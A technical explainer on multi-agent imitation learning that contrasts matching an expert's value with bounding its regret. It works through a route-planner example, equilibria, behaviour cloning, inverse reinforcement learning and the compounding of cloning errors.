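# Value learning versus regret bounds in imitation learning

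## What can be learned from demonstrations

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert at work, such as the steering angles of a driver on a track or the moves of a strong Go program. Engineers use it mostly when they cannot write down what they want. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, trains a system by trial and error on a numerical reward for each step, and that reward takes careful tuning, as Swamy notes in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (2021). Tuning is even harder when several people or machines act at once, because the designer has to specify several objectives that may conflict. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues give autonomous driving and traffic-light control as examples in *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025).

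Demonstrations show only what the expert did in the situations the expert met. How much this limit matters depends on what someone wants from the learned system, as a route planner illustrates.

### A route planner and its drivers

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) builds its analysis around a routing app. The app's developers want a new version that coordinates a group of drivers at least as well as the earlier one did. They do not know how each driver weighs travel time against tolls or hills, so the new version has to learn from demonstrations, which are the routes the earlier version recommended.

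Suppose every driver always follows the app's recommendations. The app then controls the whole fleet, and the problem is the same as imitating a single driver, except that each action is a list of instructions, one per car. If the new planner gives the same recommendations as the old one in every traffic situation that arises, traffic and each driver's trip will be the same as before, regardless of what the new planner would recommend in other situations.

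If drivers can leave their assigned routes, a driver in a hurry may turn off a long route onto a short cut through residential streets, which changes the traffic for everyone else. Suppose the old planner would have responded by sending other cars the same way, filling the short cut so that the driver saved no time. The log does not contain that response, because nobody had a reason to try the short cut under the old planner. A new planner can therefore reproduce every entry in the log and still leave the short cut empty, in which case the driver saves time by disobeying.

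*Drivers' compliance with social route recommendations* uses an experiment with a navigation app to study whether real drivers follow recommendations that serve the road system as a whole. It compares the routes that drivers chose before setting out with the routes they then drove. Compliance depended on how much time the driver had to sacrifice, on sociodemographic factors and on driving habits. The role of time is consistent with drivers weighing the advice against self-interest, but the role of habit fits that explanation less well, and a model of purely strategic drivers leaves it out.

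### States, policies and value

A state s describes the situation at one step, in enough detail that the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ depends only on s and the action a. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward r(s, a) is a number that scores taking action a in state s; Tang and colleagues keep it between −1 and 1. The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode, which for a driver is one trip.

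The value of a policy, or its return, is the total reward that it collects over an episode on average:

J(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

Here E stands for the average over the chance in both the policy and the environment. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of its steps that it spends in state s taking action a:

ρ(s, a) = (1/H) · [ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + … + P(s_H = s, a_H = a) ]

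These shares add up to one. Multiply each share by its reward, add up the products over all states and actions, scale by the number of steps, and the result is the value again:

J(π) = H · Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

This sum of products is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward. For example, a ten-step trip might have seven steps on a main road, with reward 0.5 each, and three in side streets, with reward −0.2 each. The shares of steps are 0.7 and 0.3, so the value is 10 × (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 2.9.

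The formula implies that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function. A learner can therefore achieve the same value as the expert by matching the expert's occupancy measure, without knowing the true reward. A policy's value also does not depend on what it would do in states it never reaches, since ρ is zero there.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies these definitions to a road model with about 200 million states. Each road segment is a state, and each permitted turn is a move between states. Every reward is zero or negative, and the trip ends at the destination, a state with reward zero. The value of a route is therefore minus its total penalty.

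Some papers, such as *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026), use an infinite horizon and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The occupancy measure then gives earlier visits more weight, and the value is 1/(1−γ) times the average reward under that measure. The factor 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, takes the place of the horizon H.

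### Several agents and a mediator

A Markov game extends this model to several agents that act simultaneously. Each agent i takes an action aᵢ, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_m) determines the probability of each next state. Each agent has its own reward rᵢ(s, a) and therefore its own value Jᵢ. With a single agent, the game reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

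A mediator is a system that recommends an action to each agent, as the route planner does. Its policy σ(a | s) gives the probability that it recommends the joint action a in state s. In Tang and colleagues' setup, the recommendations are private, so each driver sees only their own.

A deviation is a rule φᵢ(s, aᵢ) by which agent i replaces the recommended action aᵢ in state s with another. An obedient agent has φᵢ(s, aᵢ) = aᵢ. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013), which studies games with a single round, separates two common kinds of deviation. A switch deviation replaces one particular recommendation and follows the others, as when a driver takes the tunnel whenever a navigation app suggests the bridge. A fixed deviation chooses the same action whatever the recommendation, as when the driver always takes the tunnel. In a Markov game the rule can also depend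 on the state, so a driver may follow the app in light traffic and deviate in heavy traffic.

Write Jᵢ(σ) for agent i's value when everyone obeys the mediator, and Jᵢ(σ, φᵢ) for its value when agent i applies φᵢ and the others go on obeying. The regret of the mediator's policy is the most that any single agent could gain by deviating:

R(σ) = maxᵢ max_φᵢ [ Jᵢ(σ, φᵢ) − Jᵢ(σ) ]

Regret is never negative, because obeying the recommendation is one of the available rules and gains nothing. When regret is zero, the agents are in a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by departing from its recommendation if the others follow theirs. When R(σ) ≤ ε, the equilibrium is approximate, and no agent can gain more than ε by departing.

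Waugh and colleagues use a traffic light as an everyday example of a mediator. When two cars meet at a junction, a car that crosses while the other waits earns 0.1, a car that waits earns 0, and if both cross they crash and each gets −1. If a light gives one car green and the other red, with each car getting green half the time, both drivers earn 0.05 on average. Neither gains by disobeying, since crossing on red brings −1 and waiting on green gives up 0.1.

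In a Nash equilibrium, each agent i draws its actions from its own policy πᵢ, independently and without coordination. Each policy is a best response to the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ, meaning that Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for any alternative πᵢ′. At the junction without a light, either one driver always yields, or each crosses with probability 1/11 and earns 0 on average, including crashes. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but drivers who act independently cannot achieve the even-handed arrangement they have with the light.

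The Nash gap, or exploitability, measures how far independent policies are from a Nash equilibrium. Bergerault and colleagues define it as the largest gain that any one agent could make by switching to a best response:

NashGap(π) = maxᵢ [ max_πᵢ′ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) ]

Freihaut and colleagues study two players whose rewards are exact opposites. Their version adds the two players' gains, while Bergerault and colleagues take the larger one. The two versions differ by at most a factor of two, and both are zero if and only if the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

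### Two ways to use the demonstrations

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, with states as the inputs and the expert's actions as the labels. The learner picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. If the states are few enough to list, this policy can be found by counting, as Freihaut and colleagues explain. The probability of action a in state s is N(s, a)/N(s), the number of times the expert took a in s divided by the number of visits to s. If the expert reached a junction 40 times and turned left on 30 of them, the clone turns left with probability 0.75. The formula is undefined for states that don't appear in the data, so Freihaut and colleagues give every action the same probability there. The method is the same for a mediator, with joint recommendations as the labels. Behaviour cloning needs no simulator and no further contact with the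 expert.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains the demonstrations, often in order to train a policy on it. Rudolf Kálmán posed the problem in 1964 as inverse optimal control. Many current methods alternate between two steps. The first finds the reward function under which the expert outscores the current policy by the widest margin, and the second trains a policy to do well under that reward. The steps repeat until the expert no longer outscores the policy by much under any reward function. Unlike cloning, this requires running the candidate policy in the real environment or a simulator to see where it leads. Google's planner uses inverse reinforcement learning. According to *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), it learns from trips that people drove, whereas the imaginary app learns from an earlier planner's advice.

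### What the learner can aim for

A learner can try to match the expert's value. The measure of success is the value gap, the expert's value minus the learner's, taken for the agent who loses most:

maxᵢ [ Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ) ]

where σ_E is the expert's policy. If the gap is zero and everybody obeys, no driver is worse off than under the old planner.

Recovering the reward function is a different aim, useful for learning what the demonstrators wanted or planning for situations they never faced. Barnes notes that in routing, a reward learned for each road segment applies to any destination, whereas a learned policy has to cover each destination separately. But the same behaviour can be consistent with many reward functions. Waugh and colleagues cite the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal.

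The remaining aim is to bound regret, so that no one has much to gain by ignoring the recommendations. Tang and colleagues measure this by the regret gap, R(σ) − R(σ_E). They subtract the expert's regret because the learner can't control how much someone could gain by deviating from the expert's policy. If the old planner kept its drivers in a correlated equilibrium, R(σ_E) is zero and the regret gap equals the new planner's regret. In the short-cut example, the value gap is zero but the regret gap is nonzero.

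### Other meanings of "value" and "regret"

"Value" and "regret" each have several uses in the literature, sometimes within one paper. In "value gap", "value" means the return J, which is one number for a whole policy. The value function V(s) is the reward an agent can expect from state s onwards, so it gives a number for each state. J is the average of V(s) over the starting states, and authors often write V for both.

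Human values are what people care about, and in writing on AI, "value learning" usually means inferring them from what people do or say. A route planner comes closest to value learning when it estimates travellers' preferences. Barnes lists arrival time, tolls, directness and road surface among the things travellers trade off, and describes the aim as recovering the reward function behind their choices. That reward function is at best a model of what people want from a road, which is much narrower than their values.

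"Regret" can mean the gain from deviating, as in R(σ), or the shortfall of a policy against the best one available, J(π*) − J(π). Tang and colleagues show that the two coincide with a single agent, because an agent who is free to replace every action can turn any policy into the best one, and there are no other agents to affect. With several agents the two can differ, because a group can be in an equilibrium where no agent gains by deviating alone, even though all of them would do better if they changed their policies together.

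Online learning has a further sense. There an algorithm makes a choice xₜ in each of T rounds and suffers a loss ℓₜ(xₜ), and its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

Reg(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ ℓₜ(x)

A "no-regret" algorithm is one for which Reg(T)/T tends to zero, so its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice. The name is a little misleading because total regret can keep growing. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) cites several algorithms for one-round games whose regret grows no faster than √T, even against hostile opponents. Ignoring constants, a regret of √T is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, while average regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

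Confusion is most likely when imitation learning uses no-regret algorithms for training. The Google Maps paper uses "regret" for the shortfall of behaviour cloning and, a section earlier, has its policy follow a "no-regret strategy" during training. Swamy pairs a no-regret algorithm with one that always plays a best response, relying on a classic result that such a pair converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but the players in that game are the learner and a critic that looks for differences from the expert, not the drivers. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) makes the same separation in its proofs. It bounds the cumulative regret of a sequence of policies against a comparison policy, scoring each policy by its occupancy times a reward, and warns that this reward is not the reward of the underlying game. Small cumulative regret in this sense does not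 by itself mean that no agent would gain by deviating.

Regret in the online sense is connected to equilibrium, but under conditions that differ from those of imitation learning. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that leads to a correlated equilibrium when every agent runs it. Its bounds concern swap regret, which compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by consistently swapping some actions for others. These swaps are the online counterpart of the deviations defined above. However, the agents play repeatedly and learn from their own rewards, and an imitation learner that has only a log can't do either.

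### Where the phrase comes from

Tang and colleagues subtitled their 2024 paper "Value is Easy, Regret is Hard." They call value easy because familiar single-agent methods, applied to joint recommendations, can shrink the value gap efficiently. Regret is hard because a deviating agent can reach states that the expert never visits, and even unlimited demonstrations may not reveal what the expert would do there. Extra computing power does not supply this missing information.

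Tang and colleagues credit the idea of imitating an expert's regret to earlier work by Waugh and colleagues, who required that predicted behaviour have no more regret than the observed behaviour, whichever utility function the players have, provided it is linear in known features of the outcomes. Their games last one round, whereas in games with many steps a deviation can lead to a later state in which the expert's advice is unknown. Freihaut and colleagues call the 2024 paper seminal and write that earlier work on imitation with several agents had left the Nash gap largely unexplored.

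The "value" in the phrase is the return, not a value function, a set of human values or a recovered reward function. Tang and colleagues want a policy whose regret matches the expert's under a whole class of rewards, unlike work that looks for one reward to rationalise the expert's behaviour. A planner that copies the log can close the value gap without estimating what drivers want, so the phrase does not mean that this is easy to find out.

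## Choosing between a value guarantee and a regret guarantee

Which guarantee a use requires depends on whether anyone affected by the learned policy can change their behaviour in response to it. If nobody can, a value guarantee is enough. A company that controls every robot in its warehouse need not worry that a robot will leave its route because a shorter one is free. The new policy can then disappoint only by earning less than the expert's policy did, and the value gap measures that shortfall:

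value gap = maxᵢ [ Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ) ]

If somebody can respond, the value gap leaves out part of the problem, because it assumes that everyone goes on obeying. The regret gap covers that part:

regret gap = R(σ) − R(σ_E)

where R is again the most that any single agent could gain by deviating.

Drivers can respond, and in the navigation-app experiment their compliance depended partly on how much time they lost by complying. People who receive no recommendations count as well. If a program learns poker from strong players, its opponents can look for hands that it plays badly.

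A log of drivers complying with the old planner is weak evidence that they will comply with a new one. If no driver could gain by deviating under the old planner, the log will show full compliance, but drivers may stop complying once a new planner gives them a reason to deviate. Tang and colleagues still regard the value gap as a reasonable objective where agents are not strategic.

### Three parts of the learner's regret

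Take one agent i and one deviation φᵢ. The agent's gain from deviating under the learned policy is Jᵢ(σ, φᵢ) − Jᵢ(σ). Tang and colleagues add and subtract two quantities, the agent's value when it deviates from the expert's policy and its value when it obeys the expert. This splits the gain into three parts:

Jᵢ(σ, φᵢ) − Jᵢ(σ) =

[ Jᵢ(σ, φᵢ) − Jᵢ(σ_E, φᵢ) ]  (value gap under the deviation)

\+ [ Jᵢ(σ_E, φᵢ) − Jᵢ(σ_E) ]  (expert's own regret under the deviation)

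\+ [ Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ) ]  (ordinary value gap)

In the routing example, suppose a trip takes 30 minutes under either planner when everyone obeys, and a trip's score is minus its length in minutes. A driver who turns into the short cut still needs 30 minutes under the old planner, because it sends other cars the same way, but needs only 22 under the new planner, because the short cut stays empty. The ordinary value gap is −30 − (−30) = 0, and the old planner's regret under this deviation is also zero. The value gap under the deviation is −22 − (−30) = 8, so it accounts for the driver's whole eight-minute gain from deviating under the new planner.

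The gap under the deviation is positive when the learner serves a disobedient driver better than the expert did. This is the opposite sign convention from the ordinary value gap, which is positive when the learner serves an obedient driver worse than the expert did.

The expert's gain under any one deviation is at most R(σ_E), and each agent's ordinary value gap is at most the largest one. Taking the maximum over agents and deviations therefore gives a bound on the regret gap:

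R(σ) − R(σ_E) ≤ max_{i,φᵢ} [ Jᵢ(σ, φᵢ) − Jᵢ(σ_E, φᵢ) ] + maxᵢ [ Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ) ]

The expert's regret no longer appears, and existing imitation learning methods can already reduce the ordinary value gap, so the only new term is the value gap under the deviation. It can be large even when the ordinary value gap is small, because a deviation changes how often the agents reach each state. A learner that copies the expert well in busy traffic on the main road may copy it badly in the side streets, where the deviating driver spends the trip.

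Freihaut and colleagues similarly split the Nash gap into an exploitability gap and a value gap. They concentrate on exploitability because the value gap is easy to bound by averaging the imitation error over the states that the expert visits. Bounding exploitability requires averaging the error over the states that an agent reaches when it plays a best response.

### The two gaps with a single agent

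With one agent, the regret gap and the value gap are the same number. Tang and colleagues prove this as their Theorem D.1. A lone agent can always deviate to the best policy π*, so

R(σ) = J(π*) − J(σ)

R(σ_E) = J(π*) − J(σ_E)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels J(π*) and leaves

R(σ) − R(σ_E) = J(σ_E) − J(σ)

The right-hand side is the value gap. The proof needs the set of deviations to include one that leads to π*. Suppose an agent chooses once among actions worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and its only permitted deviation is to switch from the action worth 0 to the one worth 0.5. An expert who picks the action worth 1 has no regret, and neither does a learner who picks the one worth 0.5. The regret gap is therefore zero, although the value gap is 0.5.

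In the three-part split, the value gap under the deviation vanishes when a lone agent switches to π*, since J(σ, φ) and J(σ_E, φ) both equal J(π*), regardless of whose advice the agent ignored. This no longer holds with several agents, because a driver who ignores the planner replaces only their own actions, while the other drivers keep following the new planner in one case and the old planner in the other. For the deviating driver, the recommendations to other drivers are part of the road conditions, which imitation has changed. Regret is therefore difficult because the learned policy also guides other agents' choices.

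### What a small regret gap implies about value

A learner that matches the expert's regret also matches its value if the guarantee covers enough rewards and deviations, but not necessarily otherwise. Tang and colleagues call a class of rewards complete when it contains every function from state and joint action to a number between −1 and 1. A class of deviations is complete when each agent may replace any recommendation in any state with any of its actions. Their Theorem 4.1 shows that if both classes are complete and the largest regret gap over all rewards is zero, the value gap is also zero under every reward.

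The proof uses a reward that penalises a single event. Pick a state s′ and a joint action a′, and give every agent −1 whenever the agents take a′ in s′, and 0 otherwise. The value of the learned policy under this reward is −H·ρ_σ(s′, a′), where ρ_σ is its occupancy measure. One agent can avoid the penalty altogether by playing something else in s′ whenever the mediator recommends its part of a′. That deviation earns 0, which is the most anyone can earn, so

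R(σ) = H·ρ_σ(s′, a′)

R(σ_E) = H·ρ_E(s′, a′)

with ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure. Since the regret gap is at most zero, ρ_σ(s′, a′) ≤ ρ_E(s′, a′). The same argument works for every state and joint action. Both occupancy measures add up to one, so if the learner's is nowhere larger than the expert's, it can't be smaller anywhere either. The two are equal, and equal occupancy measures give equal values under every reward.

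The argument also applies when the regret gap is small but not zero. If the gap is at most ε under every reward, then H·ρ_σ exceeds H·ρ_E by at most ε at each of the N combinations of state and joint action. The value gap is therefore at most 2Nε. This bound is weak in a large game, where N may be in the millions.

The converse of the theorem is false. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which a learner matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly but still has regret that grows in proportion to the horizon. In that sense, regret over complete classes is the more demanding standard.

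Someone who measures regret under only one reward function, even the true one, loses the implication for value. Tang and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.2 with a game that has two equilibria of different value. Imagine two drivers who want to travel in convoy and can each take the bridge or the tunnel. Each earns 2 if both take the tunnel, 1 if both take the bridge, and 0 if they separate. (Halving the payoffs would bring them into the range from −1 to 1 without changing the argument.)

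The old planner sends both drivers through the tunnel, where each earns 2. A driver who disobeys ends up alone and earns 0, so the planner's regret is zero. The new planner sends both over the bridge, where each earns 1. A driver who disobeys again earns 0, so this planner's regret is also zero. The regret gap is 0 − 0 = 0, but the value gap is 2 − 1 = 1 for each driver.

With a penalty of −1 for crossing the bridge together, either driver could gain 1 by disobeying the new planner, but nobody could gain by disobeying the old one. The regret gap is therefore 1, as Theorem 4.1 requires for two policies that behave differently.

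### The expert's regret sets the standard

The regret gap measures the learner against the expert, so what it guarantees depends on how good the expert was. Theorem 4.4 makes the dependence explicit. If the expert's policy is within δ₁ of a correlated equilibrium, meaning R(σ_E) ≤ δ₁, and the regret gap is at most δ₂, then

R(σ) = R(σ_E) + [ R(σ) − R(σ_E) ] ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

If no driver could save more than two minutes by leaving the old planner's routes, and the regret gap is one minute, then no driver can save more than three minutes by leaving the new planner's routes.

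A small regret gap guarantees little if the expert has large regret. If the old planner's worst detour added 20 minutes to someone's trip, a new planner whose worst detour also adds 20 minutes has a regret gap of zero, yet its drivers still have good reason to disobey. Anyone who needs people to comply should therefore ask for a bound on the regret R(σ) itself. Theorem 4.4 gives one only if δ₁ is known, and it may not be possible to determine δ₁ from the demonstrations, since it depends on what the expert would have recommended after a deviation.

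The two maxima in the regret gap can also come from different people. Suppose one driver could have saved 20 minutes by ignoring the old planner and everyone else could have saved nothing, but every driver could save 20 minutes by ignoring the new one. The regret gap is still zero. Tang and colleagues describe a regret gap of zero as meaning that all agents have no more incentive to take another route than before. For a given set of rewards, it guarantees only that no agent has more incentive than the most tempted agent had before.

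Low regret does not mean a good outcome either. The convoy game has a third equilibrium, in which each driver independently takes the bridge with probability 2/3 and the tunnel with probability 1/3. The table compares it with the two equilibria above and with a planner that recommends all four combinations equally often.

| Recommendations | Value for each driver | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the tunnel | 2 | 0 |
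| Both take the bridge | 1 | 0 |
| Each takes the bridge with probability 2/3, independently | 0.67 | 0 |
| All four combinations equally often | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The planner that recommends all four combinations has the highest regret, because a driver who always takes the tunnel earns 1 instead of 0.75. Its drivers still earn more on average than in the independent equilibrium. If this planner were the expert, a learner that moved to the independent equilibrium would improve the regret gap to −0.25 but leave both drivers worse off.

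When people can respond and their welfare matters, it makes sense to ask for both guarantees. With a value guarantee, each driver knows how well they will do if everyone obeys, and a regret bound gives each driver a reason to obey as long as the others do.

### Origins in games of one round

The idea that a learner should have no more regret than the expert began with single-round games. In *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2010) sought to model the joint behaviour of several imperfect agents from a few observations. Waugh and colleagues presented *Computational Rationalization* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2011, and another version followed in 2013.

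In single-agent work, the usual move was to find a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. With several agents, "optimal" has no clear meaning for one player alone, so Waugh and colleagues used regret in its place. Each outcome has known features, such as minutes travelled and tolls paid, and a vector of weights w determines how much the players care about each. The players' true weights are unknown, so the learned behaviour σ has to meet the expert's standard of regret under all possible weights:

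R(σ, w) ≤ R(σ_E, w) for every w

Waugh and colleagues call this condition strong rationality. They require the inequality to hold for every w because, if it failed for some weights, players with those weights would prefer the old behaviour to the new.

It is impossible to check infinitely many weights one by one, but Waugh and colleagues found an equivalent condition that a computer can check. Each deviation has a list of how much it would change each feature on average. Every list for the learned behaviour must be a weighted average of the lists for the demonstrated behaviour. Suppose that under the old planner one deviation saves four minutes and costs two euros in tolls, while obeying changes nothing. A deviation under the new planner that saves two minutes and costs one euro is halfway between them. However a driver weighs time against money, the gain from this deviation is the average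 of the gains from the two old options, so it can't exceed the larger of them.

Many behaviours usually satisfy the condition because there are few features. If every joint action had its own feature, the argument behind Theorem 4.1 would imply that the learned behaviour equals the demonstrated behaviour exactly. Of the behaviours that satisfy the condition, Waugh and colleagues choose the most random one, which has maximum entropy. Among all strongly rational predictions, it has the smallest worst-case log-loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

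The same approach can predict behaviour in a new game that shares the old game's features, such as a road network with different roads. To do this, Waugh and colleagues have to assume that players who had little regret in the old game will also have little in the new one, whatever their weights. Because this assumption may not hold, they add a slack variable, which permits small violations of the condition but penalises them.

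A single-round game also removes the hardest part of the regret problem. Everyone moves at once, so one player's deviation can't change what the others do, and the log already records their actions. A learner that reproduces the frequencies of all joint actions therefore matches the expert's regret as well as its value. Tang and colleagues extended the regret gap to Markov games in 2024. They write that Fu and colleagues had briefly considered it in that setting in 2021, without exploring its properties or giving algorithms to reduce it.

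### The Nash gap, and people who adapt

Many papers report the Nash gap instead of the regret gap. The two are closely related when agents act independently, as opponents in a card game do. An agent's own recommended action then carries no information about what the others will do, so its best deviation is simply to play its best action in each state. If it may use any deviation, the regret of the joint policy equals the Nash gap:

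R(π) = NashGap(π)

regret gap = NashGap(π) − NashGap(π_E)

Bergerault and colleagues assume that the expert plays a Nash equilibrium. NashGap(π_E) is then zero, so the regret gap and the Nash gap are equal. With an imperfect expert, the Nash gap is the stricter measure because it does not subtract the expert's own regret. The Nash gap does not apply to a mediator that coordinates people, such as a traffic light, because the drivers' actions are not independent.

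Bergerault and colleagues also identify a case in which people can respond and a method that controls the value gap is still enough. Suppose that each agent's part of the expert policy is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good for that agent as any alternative, whatever the others do. The most an agent can gain by leaving the learned policy is then what it would gain by returning to the expert's:

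NashGap(π) = maxᵢ [ Jᵢ(π_Eᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) ]

When each person's best action hardly depends on what the others do, the deviation that matters most leads back towards demonstrated behaviour. For a given cloning error, the bound on the Nash gap is then only twice the usual bound on the value gap. This result is less suited to drivers on congested roads, who rarely have a dominant strategy because the best route depends on where everyone else goes.

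Regret and the Nash gap both hold the other agents' policies fixed while one agent deviates, although the others may act differently when they reach a new state. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, call such measures "oblivious" for this reason. They still consider the Nash gap appropriate when a learned policy will be deployed against players who do not adapt, or when it will be the starting point for further training towards a Nash equilibrium.

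For players who do adapt, they use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy μ and a follower then plays the best response ν*(μ). The leader's shortfall is

SubOpt(μ) = max_μ′ J₁(μ′, ν*(μ′)) − J₁(μ, ν*(μ))

where J₁ is the leader's value. A road authority that sets a toll illustrates the difference from regret. Each cell of the table gives the authority's payoff, then a driver's.

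| | Driver takes the toll road | Driver takes side streets |
|---|---|---|
| High toll | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Low toll | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

When the toll is high and the driver takes the side streets, neither the authority nor the driver can gain by changing only their own choice, so both have zero regret. But if the authority commits to a low toll, the driver moves to the toll road and the authority's payoff rises from 2 to 3. The authority's Stackelberg shortfall under the high toll is therefore at least 1. Regret doesn't include this gain because it is calculated with the driver still in the side streets when the toll changes.

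The Stackelberg measure suits a party that has its own objective and can predict how others will respond, which usually requires knowing what they want. It measures only the leader's outcome, so it can't replace a guarantee that every driver has little to gain by disobeying. The 2026 paper defines it for two players and a single round, whereas a route planner faces many drivers who adapt to one another and to the planner.

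## Matching the expert's value

Demonstrations support a value guarantee better than a regret guarantee, because they cover the states on which the expert's value depends. However, real learners copy imperfectly, and a small mistake can lead to a state that the demonstrations do not cover. How much value the learner loses as a result depends on the training method.

### The performance difference lemma

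Most bounds on the value gap start from the performance difference lemma, an identity that splits the gap between two policies into one-step differences. Let V_E(s) be the reward to expect from state s onwards if the expert acts throughout. Let Q_E(s, a) be the reward to expect if the next action is a and the expert acts after that. (Both also depend on the step number, which the notation leaves out.)

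Suppose the learner's policy π produces an episode with states s₁, …, s_H and rewards r₁, …, r_H. Since nothing remains to earn after the last step, V_E(s_{H+1}) = 0, and the following sum telescopes:

V_E(s₁) − (r₁ + … + r_H) = Σₕ [ V_E(sₕ) − rₕ − V_E(sₕ₊₁) ]

Now average over many episodes of the learner. The left side becomes J(π_E) − J(π), the value gap. On the right, rₕ + V_E(sₕ₊₁) averages to Q_E(sₕ, aₕ), which gives the lemma:

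J(π_E) − J(π) = Σₕ E_π[ V_E(sₕ) − Q_E(sₕ, aₕ) ]

Each term is the value lost through one learner action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong turn lengthens the trip by four minutes when the expert drives the rest of the way, and the learner makes that turn on one trip in ten, the turn adds 0.4 minutes to the gap.

Exchanging the two policies gives a version that averages over the expert's states and uses the learner's own value functions, V_π and Q_π:

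J(π_E) − J(π) = Σₕ E_{π_E}[ Q_π(sₕ, aₕ) − V_π(sₕ) ]

*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) credits the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford and cites an equation in Howard's 1960 book on dynamic programming.

### How a clone's errors compound

Let d(s) be the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities in state s. If the expert always takes the same action in s, d(s) is the probability that the learner takes a different one. Let ε be the average of d(s) over the steps of the expert's episodes. Behaviour cloning makes ε small because all its training data come from those episodes.

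With rewards between −1 and 1, two actions can differ in Q_π by at most 2H. The expert's choice in state s is therefore worth at most 2H·d(s) more than the learner's. Summing over the H steps in the version of the lemma that averages over the expert's states gives

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ 2εH²

Doubling the horizon quadruples the bound, because one factor of H counts the steps at which a mistake can happen and the other reflects how much a single mistake can lower the learner's value.

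The gap can grow quadratically with the number of steps, H. Suppose each step on a main road earns 1, each step on a side street earns 0, and the expert never leaves the main road. At each step on the main road, the clone turns off by mistake with probability ε, and it never finds its way back because the log has no data on side streets. By step h it has left the main road with probability about εh, so its expected loss is about ε(1 + 2 + … + H), or roughly εH²/2. For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the exact expected loss is 4.9 out of a possible 100. A clone that rejoined the main road after one step would lose only about 0.1.

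Researchers call this effect compounding errors. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed it in 2010 and showed that it can occur in an environment with only three states.

### Training against a worst-case reward

A learner that can run its policy in the environment or a simulator can observe the consequences of its mistakes. The two alternating steps of inverse reinforcement learning then form a two-player game. In each round, a reward player picks the reward from a class F that most favours the expert, and a policy player trains a new policy on that reward.

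Write J(π, f) for the value of π under reward f. Suppose the reward player picks f_k in round k, and the policy player finds a policy π_k that is optimal under f_k. Since the expert can't beat an optimal policy, J(π_E, f_k) − J(π_k, f_k) ≤ 0 in every round. If the reward player uses a no-regret algorithm, with total online regret Reg(K) after K rounds, no fixed reward would have exposed a much larger gap:

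max_f Σₖ [ J(π_E, f) − J(π_k, f) ] ≤ Reg(K)

A mixture that draws one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode falls short of the expert by at most Reg(K)/K under every reward in F, and this bound tends to zero as K grows. In practice, the policy player only approximates the optimum and a limited log gives only an estimate of J(π_E, f), which adds further error. If the remaining gap is at most εH under every reward in F, and F contains the true reward, the true value gap is also at most εH. The quadratic term disappears because ε now measures the shortfall in reward per step, which already includes the later consequences of a mistake.

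A learner can come close to the expert's value without knowing the true reward. Suppose the expert's trips average 30 minutes and 2 euros in tolls, the learner's average 30.5 minutes and 2.1 euros, and a driver's penalty is w₁ · minutes + w₂ · tolls, with both weights between 0 and 1. The value gap is then 0.5w₁ + 0.1w₂, which is at most 0.6. This bound holds whether the driver cares about time, money or both, so nobody has to estimate the weights. The feature averages are called moments, and making the learner's agree with the expert's is called moment matching. Each reward function in F defines a moment to match. The reward chosen in the last round is the one that best reveals the remaining differences between learner and expert, so it need not resemble what drivers want, and recovering their reward is a separate problem.

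A larger class F is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also contains more rewards that reflect accidental features of a small log.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced this way of matching an expert's performance in 2004, for rewards that are linear in d known features. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire recast it as a game in 2007. Both methods assume that the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions. According to Moulin and colleagues, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to d for the 2004 method and to log d for the 2007 method. Swamy, Choudhury, Bagnell and Wu gave a general treatment in 2021, including the εH bound.

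The main cost is computation. As Tang and colleagues note, the policy player has to solve a hard reinforcement learning problem again and again.

### Asking the expert on the learner's own states

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), published by Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell in 2011, uses a queryable expert instead of a worst-case reward. The learner runs its current policy, and the expert labels each state the learner visits with the action the expert would take there. The learner adds these labels to its dataset, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats. If the learner strays from the states the expert would visit, the expert's labels show it how to get back.

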